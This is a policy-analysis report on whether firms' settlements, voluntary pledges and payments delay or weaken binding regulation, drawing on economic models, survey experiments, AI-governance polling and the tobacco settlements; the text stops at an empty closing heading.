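# Do partial concessions by AI firms defuse pressure for binding rules?

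## The claim and how it can be tested

Companies that face demands for a new law often make partial concessions before any law passes. They settle a lawsuit, publicly promise to change their behavior, or pay the people who are complaining. A familiar claim in political economy is that these concessions reduce the number of people pushing for the law, and that legislators then pass it later, pass a weaker version or drop it.

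Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would fine AI companies whose chatbots harm children. A month before the vote, the largest company settles with a bereaved family, announces parental controls and gives money to a children's charity. If partial concessions defuse pressure for binding rules, the bill should then lose votes. A sceptic would expect it to gain votes, because the company has shown that parental controls are possible and legislators can ask why its competitors lack them. Both arguments are plausible, and economists have developed versions of each.

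All three of the company's moves are partial concessions, which are steps a company takes under pressure that give critics some of what they want but stop short of the rule they seek. A settlement ends a lawsuit or an investigation, usually for money, and binds only its parties, so it places no obligations on other companies. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that no law obliges the company to make or keep. A one-off payment is a single transfer of money, or something worth money, that does not restrict the company's future conduct. Real deals often combine the three.

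A binding rule is a duty in a statute or regulation that applies whether or not the company agrees, and that carries a penalty. Even a law that only makes companies publish their safety policies is binding if a company that refuses has to pay a fine. Government backing alone does not make a measure binding. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists the G7 code of conduct for AI and Canada's code for generative AI as voluntary measures, although governments backed both.

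A concession forestalls a binding rule if it delays, weakens or prevents the rule. Economists often call this preemption, but American lawyers use that word for the power of a federal law to override state laws. This report therefore uses "forestalling" for the political effect and "federal preemption" for the legal one.

### The bargaining model

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) give the standard account of forestalling in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. They start from the fact that political action is expensive for the people who want a law, and they treat a campaign for one much like a new firm's entry into a market. In textbook models, an established firm deters a newcomer by making entry unprofitable, whereas here the company deters its opponents by making them better off, so they have less to gain from a law.

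Suppose a law is worth 60 to its supporters and winning it takes 40 in money and effort. They campaign and come out 20 ahead. Now suppose the company first takes a voluntary step worth 25 to them. The law would then add only 35, less than the 40 needed to win it, so they don't campaign. They end up 25 ahead instead of 20. The company gains too, provided the step burdens it less than the law would have.

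Any step worth more than 20 would have stopped the campaign, because the law would then add less than the 40 it would cost to win. Supporters stood to gain 20 from campaigning, after costs, so if they judge the step correctly, a concession large enough to stop them also leaves them no worse off. The company has little reason to offer much more. The concession needed also shrinks as campaigning gets harder. If winning the law cost 55, a step worth 6 would be enough, so groups that struggle to organise can expect smaller concessions.

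Thomas Lyon, one of the model's three creators, concluded in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine *Regulation*, that voluntary action spares everyone the cost of a political fight. If it turns out to be too little, he argued, activists can return with the resources they have saved.

That holds only if the supporters can tell how much the step delivers. If it looks like 25 but delivers 10, they still stop, but they end up with 10 instead of 20. Had they known, they would have carried on, because the law still offered 50 for a cost of 40. Lyon's reply that they can come back later holds only if they find out while there is still a chance to legislate.

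The economist Matthieu Glachant built a model around this weakness. As Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, observes, almost no voluntary agreements with polluters are legally binding. The only punishment for breaking one is the law that the polluter hoped to avoid, and that law comes later. The polluter therefore keeps its word only if

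*C*(*B*) ≤ *δ* [*C*(*L*) + *x*(*L*)]

where *C*(*B*) is the cost of the promised clean-up, *C*(*L*) the cost of the clean-up that the legislature would impose, *x*(*L*) what the polluter would spend on lobbying over that law, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, the weight it gives to future costs. If the promise costs 30 and the law plus lobbying would cost 50, a patient company with a *δ* of 0.8 compares 30 with 40 and complies. An impatient one with a *δ* of 0.5 compares 30 with 25 and does not. It may still sign, purely to postpone the law.

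In Glachant's model, agreements never reach the ideal level of clean-up, but they are sometimes better than the law that a heavily lobbied legislature would write. However, a legislature that gives in easily to lobbyists also makes a weak threat, and only that threat makes the company keep its promise.

Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases where membership grew. This supports the first half of the argument, that companies make concessions under threat, but the second half, that legislators then don't pass the law, needs other evidence.

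Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, combine boycotts, self-regulation and public regulation in a single dynamic model. Their results depend on whether a regulator is ready to act. Without one, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists gain from being able to pressure companies directly. With an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to head off regulation, and activists' ability to pressure them directly leaves activists worse off and firms better off. Self-regulation saves administrative costs in the model but also brings delay. A regulator who thinks the company may move first has a reason to wait. The same pledge can therefore help critics in a country with no prospect of a law and hurt them in a country where a law was close.

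### How a concession could hold back a law

The most direct route runs through voters. People who believe that a company is dealing with a problem have less reason to want a law about it. Neil Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), the university's business school, described firms as trying to signal to citizens, activist groups and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves and that onerous regulation is unnecessary. Scholars had rarely examined whether private initiatives change what the electorate wants, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, with the notable exception of Malhotra and two colleagues, whose experiments on voters, activists and officials appear in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*

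The chemical industry tried the approach on a large scale. After toxic gas from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, a survey by the American trade association found that the public trusted chemical firms about as little as tobacco and nuclear power firms. The association then required every member to join Responsible Care, a programme of codes on health, safety and the environment. Lyon, in *Regulation*, lists keeping the government at bay among the programme's main aims, and quotes a past president of the association calling it "the industry's franchise to operate". The industry's aim is fairly clear, but it is harder to say whether any particular law failed because of Responsible Care.

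Concessions can also break up a coalition. In the worked example, the law is worth 60 to all the supporters together. Suppose it is worth 35 to one group and 25 to another, and they split the cost of 40 evenly. The company then gives the second group something worth 6 that the law would otherwise have won for it. The law now adds only 19 for that group, less than its share of 20, so it leaves. The first group would have to bear the full 40 for a law worth 35, so it gives up too. The company has conceded only 6, whereas a concession aimed at all the supporters would have had to be worth more than 20. The supporters together are worse off than if they had won the law, even though nobody was misled. Payments to chosen recipients are well suited to this.

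Officials have their own reasons to accept a voluntary pledge. A minister who announces one can claim a result that day, while a bill may take years and then fail. Some governments have also made it a principle to prefer alternatives to regulation. *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), a study by the RSPB, the British bird conservation charity, describes UK rules from 2010 that let departments introduce new regulation only after showing that alternatives, including voluntary schemes, could not achieve the same aim. Under such a principle, a pledge can delay a rule without changing anyone's mind, because officials have to wait for the pledge to fail.

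Delay is valuable to a company in itself, because legislative sessions end, sponsors lose their seats, and a product can spread so widely that any rule would disrupt its users. Glachant's insincere signer signs to gain this delay.

Settlements defuse pressure partly by cutting the legal process short. A lawsuit forces a company to hand over documents, puts witnesses under oath and gives reporters court dates to cover. A settlement before trial ends all that, often with no ruling on whether the company did wrong. The plaintiffs may also stop taking part in the public debate, and they are often the people whose testimony would have influenced legislators most.

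### How a concession could bring a law closer

Regulators seldom know what a rule would cost, and the companies opposing it have an incentive to exaggerate. A company that voluntarily does what the rule would require reveals that cost. Lyon's example is DuPont, the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol propellants that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 called for a 50 percent cut in production by 1999. After substantial new evidence tied CFCs to ozone loss in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999. By June 1990, governments had amended the protocol to require a complete phase-out by 2000.

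Many observers credited DuPont with the tighter standard. DuPont also gained the most from it, since its CFC patents had expired, margins were thin, and it was well ahead in producing substitutes. But the 1988 evidence gave governments a reason to tighten the protocol regardless of what DuPont did, so it is hard to tell how much credit DuPont deserves.

A company can also visibly break a promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores AI companies' public conduct against what they promised in 2023, and a legislator can use such scores to argue that voluntary promises have been tried and have fallen short. That argument is weaker if the company can rewrite the promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, report on themselves without outside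 verification and revise their commitments alone. It gives the example of Anthropic, which did not consult government bodies or outside safety researchers when it changed its safety framework, the published policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models.

Some companies keep their promises and resent competitors that made none. Alcoa, the aluminium producer, cut its greenhouse gas emissions 22.5 percent below their 1990 level and then decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation. The head of its energy division said that a law that handed out emission permits ought to take past progress into account. President George W. Bush's administration encouraged such thinking, perhaps by accident. It pressed industry for voluntary pledges that would reduce the demand for a law, while promising early movers credits that would have value only if a law passed. As Lyon's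 *Regulation* article notes, this gave a growing group of firms a stake in the rule that the pledges were supposed to make unnecessary.

Lyon contrasts industries that act together to protect themselves from regulation with individual firms that act alone to get ahead of rivals. If that is right, a commitment's breadth matters, meaning the share of the industry that joins. Its depth is how much each member must do. A broad, shallow pledge is the most likely to forestall regulation, because every firm can cite it as evidence that it is acting, and few firms take on costs that they would want a law to impose on the rest.

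### Why timing proves little

If a bill dies months after a company makes a pledge, the timing alone doesn't show that the pledge killed it. Companies concede when pressure is at its peak, and from a peak it tends to fall whatever anyone does. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that calls for tighter rules were mounting when AI executives signed voluntary standards with President Trump in September 2026. Timing alone doesn't show that a pledge led to a law either, since one public outcry may have produced both.

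Pledges can also be a result of weak pressure for binding rules, because governments that cannot or will not legislate seek pledges instead. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) describes how this happened with President Clinton's energy tax. Lobbyists began planning against the tax in December 1992, before Clinton took office. The president of the National Association of Manufacturers helped organise 1,400 lobby groups into an alliance against it. By June 1993 the proposal was full of loopholes, and the White House, facing defeat in the Senate, dropped it. In October the administration published a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes.

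The energy tax had failed four months before the plan appeared, but anyone who looked only at the years after 1993 would find many voluntary programmes and no tax, and might well wrongly infer forestalling. Lyon and Maxwell also interviewed current and former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, and none described a regulatory threat as important in creating such programmes. The agency used the programmes where it had no legal authority to demand more. Companies joined for the technical help and the publicity.

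A voluntary programme introduced after a bill fails may still have contributed to the bill's defeat. Lyon argues that an industry has more reason to spend money on defeating a bill if it expects a subsidised voluntary programme in its place. The order of events would hide this effect, because the programme begins only after the bill has failed.

### Four questions for each case

To get beyond the calendar, the evidence on any given concession has to answer four questions.

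1. Which binding rule was in play? There has to be a particular bill, regulation or credible plan for one, with some chance of success. If no rule was near, there was little to forestall, and on Egorov and Harstad's model the critics may have gained from what they got.

2. What did the company concede? The answer covers the kind of concession, who received it, its breadth and depth, and how much the company delivered compared with how much it seemed to offer. The difference between 25 and 10 in the worked example is the difference between a fair bargain and a bad one.

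3. What became of the rule? Legislators may have passed it, delayed it or dropped it. They may have passed something weaker than the first proposal, which is dilution, or written the voluntary practice into law, which is codification. In the United States a state rule can also fall to federal preemption, and then the cause may lie in Congress and have little to do with any concession.

4. What shows that the concession made the difference? A sponsor who withdraws a bill and cites the pledge is good evidence, as is a settlement that obliges a critic to stop campaigning. So is a comparison between similar bills in places with and without the concession. An offer is weaker evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies asking for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation, which establishes what they hoped to buy. Whether they got it depends on what officials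 did next, and on whether those officials had meant to regulate in the first place.

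## Survey experiments on whether voluntary action lowers support for regulation

Survey experiments can show cause and effect more clearly than the timing of real pledges and laws can. Researchers randomly assign people to read about a company's voluntary action or not, or to read versions that differ in the details of the action. If support for a law then differs between the groups, the description caused the difference. The method tests only part of the claim, since a change in survey answers may not affect what legislators do. It still provides the best evidence on whether voluntary action reduces pressure for regulation by changing public opinion, though the main experiments have produced conflicting results.

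### When a whole industry joins

Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effects. They asked about six environmental issues, including bans on plastic packaging for food and drink and on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide that harms bees. Each respondent rated a proposed regulation on a 100-point scale, read about a voluntary programme by the companies concerned, and then rated the regulation again. The researchers randomly varied the programme's depth and whether the whole industry or only half of it took part.

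The respondents were activists from the Audubon Society (an American bird conservation organisation), members of the general public, and government officials, all of whom can push for a law.

| Group | Respondents | Support before reading | Fall after a broad, deep programme | Fall after a broad, shallow programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon activists | 2,374 | 69 | 20 | 14 |
| General public | 1,708 | 50 | 10 to 11 | 10 to 11 |
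| Government officials | 923 | 39 | 11 | 9 |

A broad, deep programme lowered activists' support to 49, about where the public's support had started. Narrow programmes hardly changed activists' support. When only half of the industry took part, their support fell by 2 to 3 points.

Some of this is reasonable, as the bargaining model suggests. The comparison between deep and shallow programmes is more worrying. People judging a programme by how much it delivered should have given a shallow one much less credit than a deep one. Activists gave it somewhat less, but the public gave it about the same credit, and officials nearly the same. A company that wants to calm public opinion therefore has little reason to make its programme deep, provided it can get its competitors to sign.

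A follow-up experiment set participation at 55, 75, 95 or 100 percent of the industry. Across the study as a whole, voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation most when every company joined. For wind turbines, however, a voluntary programme could increase support for regulation.

Legislators don't give activists, voters and officials equal weight, and nobody knows what the true weights are. Malhotra and colleagues therefore combined the groups under different assumptions about how much political power each one has. With equal power, and with the activists' baseline at 72 in this calculation, average support starts at

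(72 + 50 + 39) / 3 ≈ 54.

A broad, shallow programme takes about 14 points from the activists, 10 from the public and 9 from officials, which leaves

(58 + 40 + 30) / 3 ≈ 43.

Support has crossed the midpoint of the scale, and the companies have done little to earn it.

The result doesn't depend much on weighting the three groups equally. Before the programme, the public is exactly at the midpoint of 50, so the balance depends on the other two groups. Activists are 22 points above the midpoint and officials 11 below it, so supporters of regulation prevail whenever activists have more than half as much power as officials. That holds for two-thirds of the possible divisions of power among the three groups. In Malhotra's summary for Stanford GSB, the chance that supporters prevail drops to 16 percent after a broad, shallow programme and to 4 percent after a broad, deep one. He concluded that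 "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective" (greenwashing means exaggerating one's environmental record) and that outside monitoring of such programmes therefore matters more.

The design may have inflated these numbers by asking people to rate a law both before and after they read a paragraph about a voluntary programme. People can guess from the repeated question that the paragraph is supposed to matter, and some will adjust their answer for that reason alone.

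### When the companies and the bills are real

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tested the same idea with real companies' published pledges. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for such corporate efforts.) They registered their plans in advance and ran two experiments with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to be representative of the US population.

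The first experiment concerned Coca-Cola and plastic waste. Some participants read about the company's pledges and others did not. The law was a bottle bill, which adds a deposit to the price of a drink and refunds it when the buyer returns the bottle. Participants also read that Coca-Cola supported the bill, that it opposed the bill, or nothing about its position. Coca-Cola has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others, so the experiment could describe either position without misleading anyone.

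The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They made Coca-Cola look more moral and credible, but this did not help the company persuade people, whether it supported or opposed the bill. This is evidence against the common worry that a company can use the goodwill it earns from pledges to talk the public out of a law.

Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to make forestalling as likely as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have firm views about them and because Malhotra's team had found its largest effect there. The voluntary action was by Walmart, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth vouched for it. Every participant also read arguments against regulation, so that opposing it would feel acceptable. The researchers then asked about a ban on lawn and garden use, a full ban, and a labelling requirement.

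Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when Kim and colleagues compared people who had read about Walmart with people who had not, and by about 5 points when they compared the same people before and after reading. A 3-point change is around a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), and they regard it as too small to matter in practice. The larger before-and-after figure fits the suspicion that asking people twice exaggerates effects, although the effect here was a rise in support.

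The small overall effect seems to have come from two larger effects that nearly cancelled out. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support for a law. These readers also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the regulation, a belief associated with more support. This is roughly what the competing theories of forestalling would predict if both were partly right.

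This result is consistent with the earlier study, in which narrow programmes also had little effect. A single company's programme is narrow, even when the company is as large as Walmart. But Kim and colleagues also repeated the industry-wide version and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on how they had understood the material, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant. In the original public sample, it had fallen by 10 or 11 points.

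It is hard to know which study's estimate to trust. The newer study is the better guide to how people respond to an ordinary corporate pledge, since it used real marketing material and live policy proposals. However, corporate environmental promises had become very common by the time it ran, and the researchers worried that participants might already assume companies were acting. If they did, their support for regulation was already lower before the experiment began, and one more pledge could not lower it much further. A null result could therefore mean that years of earlier pledges had already reduced support.

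### When the law copies the company

The law professors David Dana and Janice Nadler reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that a company's action can make a law more popular. Their two studies looked at practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes the project, gives the example of McDonald's. If the company stops selling eggs from caged hens, its customers might become more willing to support a law against cages, or they might conclude that the market has dealt with the matter.

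Dana and Nadler reasoned that announcing a change in corporate practice might prompt people to see the issue as one that needed regulating. They found that such announcements can increase support for legislation, and that the effect depends on a person's politics. Kim and colleagues describe the increase as moderate and stronger among conservatives.

One possible explanation is that conservatives are more likely to suspect that a regulation will damage business, and a large company that has already adopted the practice is good evidence that it won't. Liberals may not have needed the reassurance. If so, the effect should be largest where opponents of a law argue mainly that it costs too much, and small where nearly everyone already supports it. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could cite corporate endorsements when they explain a bill to the public.

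The two lines of research also asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation requiring the practice the company had adopted. Malhotra and colleagues asked whether a modest voluntary programme reduces support for much stricter regulations, which they call "draconian". Both findings could therefore be correct. An egg producer that gives up cages may increase support for a ban on cages while reducing support for a ban on industrial egg farming.

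A concession may move people towards whatever the company is already doing, making it easier to write that practice into law but making anything stronger look excessive. No experiment has tested that combination directly, and the neonicotinoid results give it limited support, because overall support rose even though one of the three proposals was a full ban. If the account is right, a bill's sponsors would count a law that copies the pledge as a success, while people who wanted the stricter version would see it as diluted.

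### The Swiss referendum

Most of these surveys asked Americans about laws they would never vote on. Switzerland's Responsible Business Initiative gave people something closer to a real decision. It would have amended the Swiss constitution to require companies to check for human rights and environmental abuses throughout their supply chains, and made Swiss parent companies liable in Swiss courts for violations abroad.

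*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people, conducted while such regulation was under debate. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Reading about corporate self-regulation lowered that figure, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

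NRP 73's *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, a summary of the research project behind the survey, suggests what "credible" meant. Voluntary measures reduced support for regulation if companies committed to external audits and kept up cooperation across sectors. The second condition resembles breadth in the American experiments, so in both studies companies had to act together. The first condition is harder to reconcile with the American results, because the public there gave a shallow programme as much credit as a deep one. Perhaps the Swiss respondents cared less about how much the companies promised than about whether anyone would check, since even a small promise can be audited.

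The Swiss were also considering an unusually strong alternative. *What does the public think about corporate responsibility?*, a 2019 account of the team's research, reports that people preferred the stricter options when they compared policies. They preferred a duty to report publicly to a duty to hold regular talks with the authorities, and they liked liability for damage abroad most. Most also thought that Switzerland should act without waiting for other countries. Voluntary measures can thus lower support for a law even when people still prefer it to milder options.

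The initiative failed on 29 November 2020. Peter (2021) reports in *No liability regulations for Swiss multinationals* that 50.7 percent of voters said yes, but a constitutional amendment also needs a majority of the cantons, and only nine of the 26 were in favour. The business federation economiesuisse counts eight in *Vote on Responsible Business Initiative*, and adds that the proposal did best in the big cities while rural areas voted against it.

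The vote can't show whether voluntary initiatives caused the proposal to fail, because nobody can rerun the campaign without them and the rule on cantons was enough to defeat it even though a national majority had approved it. Support was about 60 percent in the survey and 50.7 percent in the vote. The questions differed and voters are not a random sample, but that gap is about as large as the effect of a broad programme on the American public. Campaigns, turnout and voting rules can easily change the outcome as much as a pledge does. Even a small effect may decide a close vote, though, and a fall of one percentage point would have left the proposal without a popular majority.

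A separate survey by the same Swiss researchers suggests how a government could accept a voluntary scheme without giving up on a law. In *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance* (2021), Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer asked 1,941 Swiss citizens to choose between pairs of schemes for pesticides and for the carbon footprint of finance, each combining company action with state oversight. People preferred schemes with monitoring, transparency and a trigger that would bring in new legislation if the voluntary part failed. Such a trigger addresses the problem in Glachant's model that a company can sign a promise just to gain time.

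The survey also found a drawback to letting companies and other outside groups help design a policy, as respondents then held parliament somewhat less responsible for the result. A politician who fears blame for a failed policy therefore has a reason to prefer a joint scheme, whether or not it works. NRP 73 also reports that citizens were willing to reward companies for voluntary environmental action with, for example, softer enforcement. A voluntary programme could in that case weaken an existing law in practice, which a survey about support for new laws would not detect.

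### From bees and bottles to AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people about an AI company's pledge changes their support for an AI law. Any conclusion about AI therefore has to be extrapolated from experiments on packaging, insecticides and supply chains.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) come fairly close to testing whether voluntary action lowers support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, they gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies to adopt AI. Good news about AI can evidently shift opinion on regulating it, but a company's promise to behave differs from good news because it also reminds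 people that there is a problem to address.

Views on self-regulation in AI depend heavily on how a survey asks about it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented policies. Each policy combined a goal, an authority in charge and either national or international rules. These features varied at random, so the researchers could isolate each one's effect. Whether a policy put safety or innovation first changed the chance that people chose it by 12 percentage points, compared with only about 3 points for whether governments or technology companies were in charge.

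Preferences also varied a lot by country and by use. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority, those in India and South Africa had no significant preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards the companies. For AI in the workplace, as opposed to policing or warfare, there was no clear preference overall. It seems that a good voluntary programme could overcome such a weak preference, especially if people came to see the programme as the safer option.

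Direct questions produce much larger gaps. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65 percent preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22 percent preferred voluntary review. Respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24. The institute is an advocacy group that favours regulation, and it recruited its respondents from online opt-in panels, so the exact margins deserve some caution. Still, even if a pledge moved ten of every hundred voters from required to voluntary review, which would be a very strong effect by the standards of these experiments, required review would lead by 55 percent to 32. Voters aged 18 to 34 are a partial exception, since only half of them preferred required review.

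In the same poll, support for a strict measure was lower when the alternative was a moderate rule rather than no rule. 57 percent wanted to ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them with no rules for AI, but support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was to allow them with mandatory guardrails. The milder option was still a binding rule, however, and a company's unenforced promise may be much less attractive.

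The main reason to think that voluntary action may not lower support for regulation is that people distrust AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports on a June survey of 1,690 US adults. Asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43 percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15 percent thought the motives were equally mixed, and a third did not feel able to judge. The suspicion extends to both parties. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans would give the government the final word in a safety dispute with an AI company.

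These answers concern proposed laws, and people may judge a company more favorably when it changes its own conduct. If they don't, the Swiss result suggests that an AI pledge would do little to reduce support for regulation, because only credible initiatives had a large effect there. Yet distrust of companies may do less to sustain support for regulation than this implies. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted technology firms were about as likely to support AI regulation as people who did not. A company can also partly make up for a lack of trust by letting outsiders check its work. In the Verasight survey, 89 percent wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release. The Swiss result suggests that an industry pledge to undergo such reviews would be the kind most likely to reduce support for a law.

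AI companies have mostly not gone that far, and their record of compliance is mixed. Participants in an experiment who read about a programme can reasonably assume that the companies will carry it out, but real companies scored 52 percent on average in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Voters who never hear about the shortfall may react as the participants did, but if they do hear about it, the effect could shrink or reverse. A single survey cannot show which will happen, because it measures opinion just after people learn of a promise, long before anyone could find out whether the company kept it.

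An AI pledge may affect activists and officials more than the general public. The margins in favour of regulation in the 2026 polls were so wide that support could fall a good deal and most voters would still want it. In the original experiment, support for regulation fell most among activists, who decide whether a campaign continues. Officials started out sceptical and became more so after a programme with few demands. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results, which come from the general public, are little evidence of whether voluntary efforts make regulators more receptive to companies or persuade campaigners to spend their time on companies instead of legislation.

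## Tobacco and opioid settlements

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion. The main tobacco bill in Congress had failed five months earlier, and the companies had at first asked Congress for a law. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco until June 2009, but that delay does not by itself show that the settlement forestalled regulation.

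### A deal that needed Congress

In August 1996 the FDA had already issued a binding rule that barred sales of cigarettes to anyone under 18 and restricted advertising that children would see, on the theory that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The companies sued, and in April 1997 a federal court upheld the agency's power over tobacco but not over tobacco advertising.

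Meanwhile, forty-one states were suing to recover what they had spent treating smokers, mainly through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. On 20 June 1997 the companies and a group of state attorneys general announced a deal. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (1997) reproduces the text, which begins "This legislation would mandate". The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, follow the FDA's rule and accept further limits on marketing. In return, the deal would end the state lawsuits and all class actions, and cap the damages that individual smokers could collect from the industry each year.

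*Tobacco, Opioids, and Global Settlements* (2019), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that only Congress could clearly place tobacco under the FDA or take away the claims of people who had not signed the bargain. An attorney general can drop a state's own lawsuit but not a smoker's. The companies therefore needed a law to protect them from those claims, and health groups needed one to get FDA regulation. Both the companies and the attorneys general petitioned Congress for help.

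The proposed terms would have limited the FDA's power to regulate nicotine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, the agency would have had to hold trial-like hearings before ordering any cut in nicotine, prove the change would not create a black market, and wait 12 years before proposing to eliminate nicotine altogether. Public health officials objected to these limits.

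Senator John McCain's bill to carry out the deal raised the price to $516 billion, set stiffer penalties if youth smoking did not fall, and gave the companies less protection from lawsuits. The companies withdrew their support and spent $40 million on advertisements that called the bill a huge tax increase. On 17 June 1998, senators voted 57 to 42 in favor of ending debate. CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* reports that this was three votes short of the 60 needed, although the bill appeared to have majority support.

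For four weeks, senators had debated how to spend the money, how to compensate tobacco farmers and how much to pay the states' private lawyers. According to the Congressional Research Service, they did not debate the FDA provisions. The bill seems to have failed over money and legal protection, and the proposal to regulate tobacco failed with it.

Forty-six states went back to the companies and, on 23 November 1998, reached the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA), a contract that required no action by Congress. The companies agreed to make annual payments with no end date, restrict their marketing, close certain industry organisations, fund a foundation to prevent youth smoking, and give the public access to documents from the lawsuits. The other four states had already settled separately for about $40 billion.

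| | 1997 proposal | McCain bill | Master Settlement Agreement | 2009 Tobacco Control Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | $516 billion | About $206 billion | Fees to fund the regulator |
| FDA authority | Yes, with tight limits | Yes | No | Yes, but no power to ban cigarettes or eliminate nicotine |
| Protection from lawsuits | Broad | Less than in 1997 | Only from suits by the settling governments | None |
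| Penalties if youth smoking stays high | Yes | Yes, stiffer | No | No |

The National Association of Attorneys General's *Powers and Duties* (2021) emphasises that many provisions of the failed bill ended up in the MSA, but the Congressional Research Service calls the MSA's resemblance to the 1997 proposal superficial. The MSA did not require shop licensing or ingredient disclosure, and it did not limit indoor smoking.

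The companies did, however, agree to take down their billboards, which a law could not easily have required. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds because it violated the companies' freedom of speech. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes* notes that the FDA left out a similar ban when it later reissued its 1996 rule. A settlement is not always weaker than a law, because a company can agree to give up a right that a legislature cannot take away.

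### How the states came to need the companies

The MSA payments rise with inflation and fall when cigarette sales fall. Each state receives a fixed share of a national total. A state that persuades its residents to stop smoking barely reduces its own payment, because they are a small part of the national market. A federal rule that cut sales everywhere by a tenth would reduce every state's payment by nearly a tenth. The states therefore stood to lose more settlement money from federal action than from their own anti-smoking campaigns.

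Many governments then borrowed against the money by selling bonds that they promised to repay from future tobacco payments. By April 2003, governments in 17 states had issued about $19 billion of these bonds, according to *Philip Morris makes tobacco payment, market still leery*.

That spring, a court case in Illinois gave the states a financial reason to side with Philip Morris. Smokers had won a $10.1 billion judgment against the company for misrepresenting the safety of "light" cigarettes. To appeal, it had to post a $12 billion bond, which the smokers could collect on if the appeal failed. Philip Morris warned that if it posted the bond, it might miss a $2.5 billion payment to the states. The Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris* reports that 37 attorneys general asked the judge to reduce the bond. California alone stood to lose $330.7 million.

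Officials who had sued Philip Morris a few years earlier were now asking a court to lower its bond so that it could keep paying their states. But the attorneys general also asked in their brief for a bond large enough to protect the Illinois smokers, as the Washington State Attorney General pointed out at the time. The judge lowered the bond a day before the payment was due.

State legislatures made such help permanent by capping appeal bonds. The stated purpose of California's statute is to "secure and protect" the MSA money, according to *Laws, Regulations and Annotations* (2024), published by the state's tax department, the CDTFA. A 2004 South Carolina law listed in the American Tort Reform Association's *Appeal Bond Reform* excuses companies that signed the MSA from posting a bond. By 2021, 47 states and Puerto Rico limited appeal bonds or did not require them, and Altria, Philip Morris's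 parent company, told investors that this had substantially reduced its risk. Business groups wanted caps for all kinds of defendants, so tobacco money does not explain the rules in all 47 states.

These measures protected the companies from ruinous verdicts in private lawsuits. The payment formula gave states a reason to oppose federal regulation, but the measures are not evidence that states did so.

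Little of the money went to reducing smoking. The MSA did not specify how states should spend it, and in 1999 Congress gave up the federal government's claim to a share and removed any remaining restrictions on spending. From 2000 to 2005, states allocated 3.5 percent of their payments to tobacco control and 22.9 percent to covering budget shortfalls, according to federal auditors' figures cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco* (2013). A 2018 study found that over 20 years states spent 2.4 percent of their combined revenue from the MSA and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking and helping people quit. The McCain bill would have reserved 22 percent of its trust fund for tobacco control.

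### Did the settlement delay the law?

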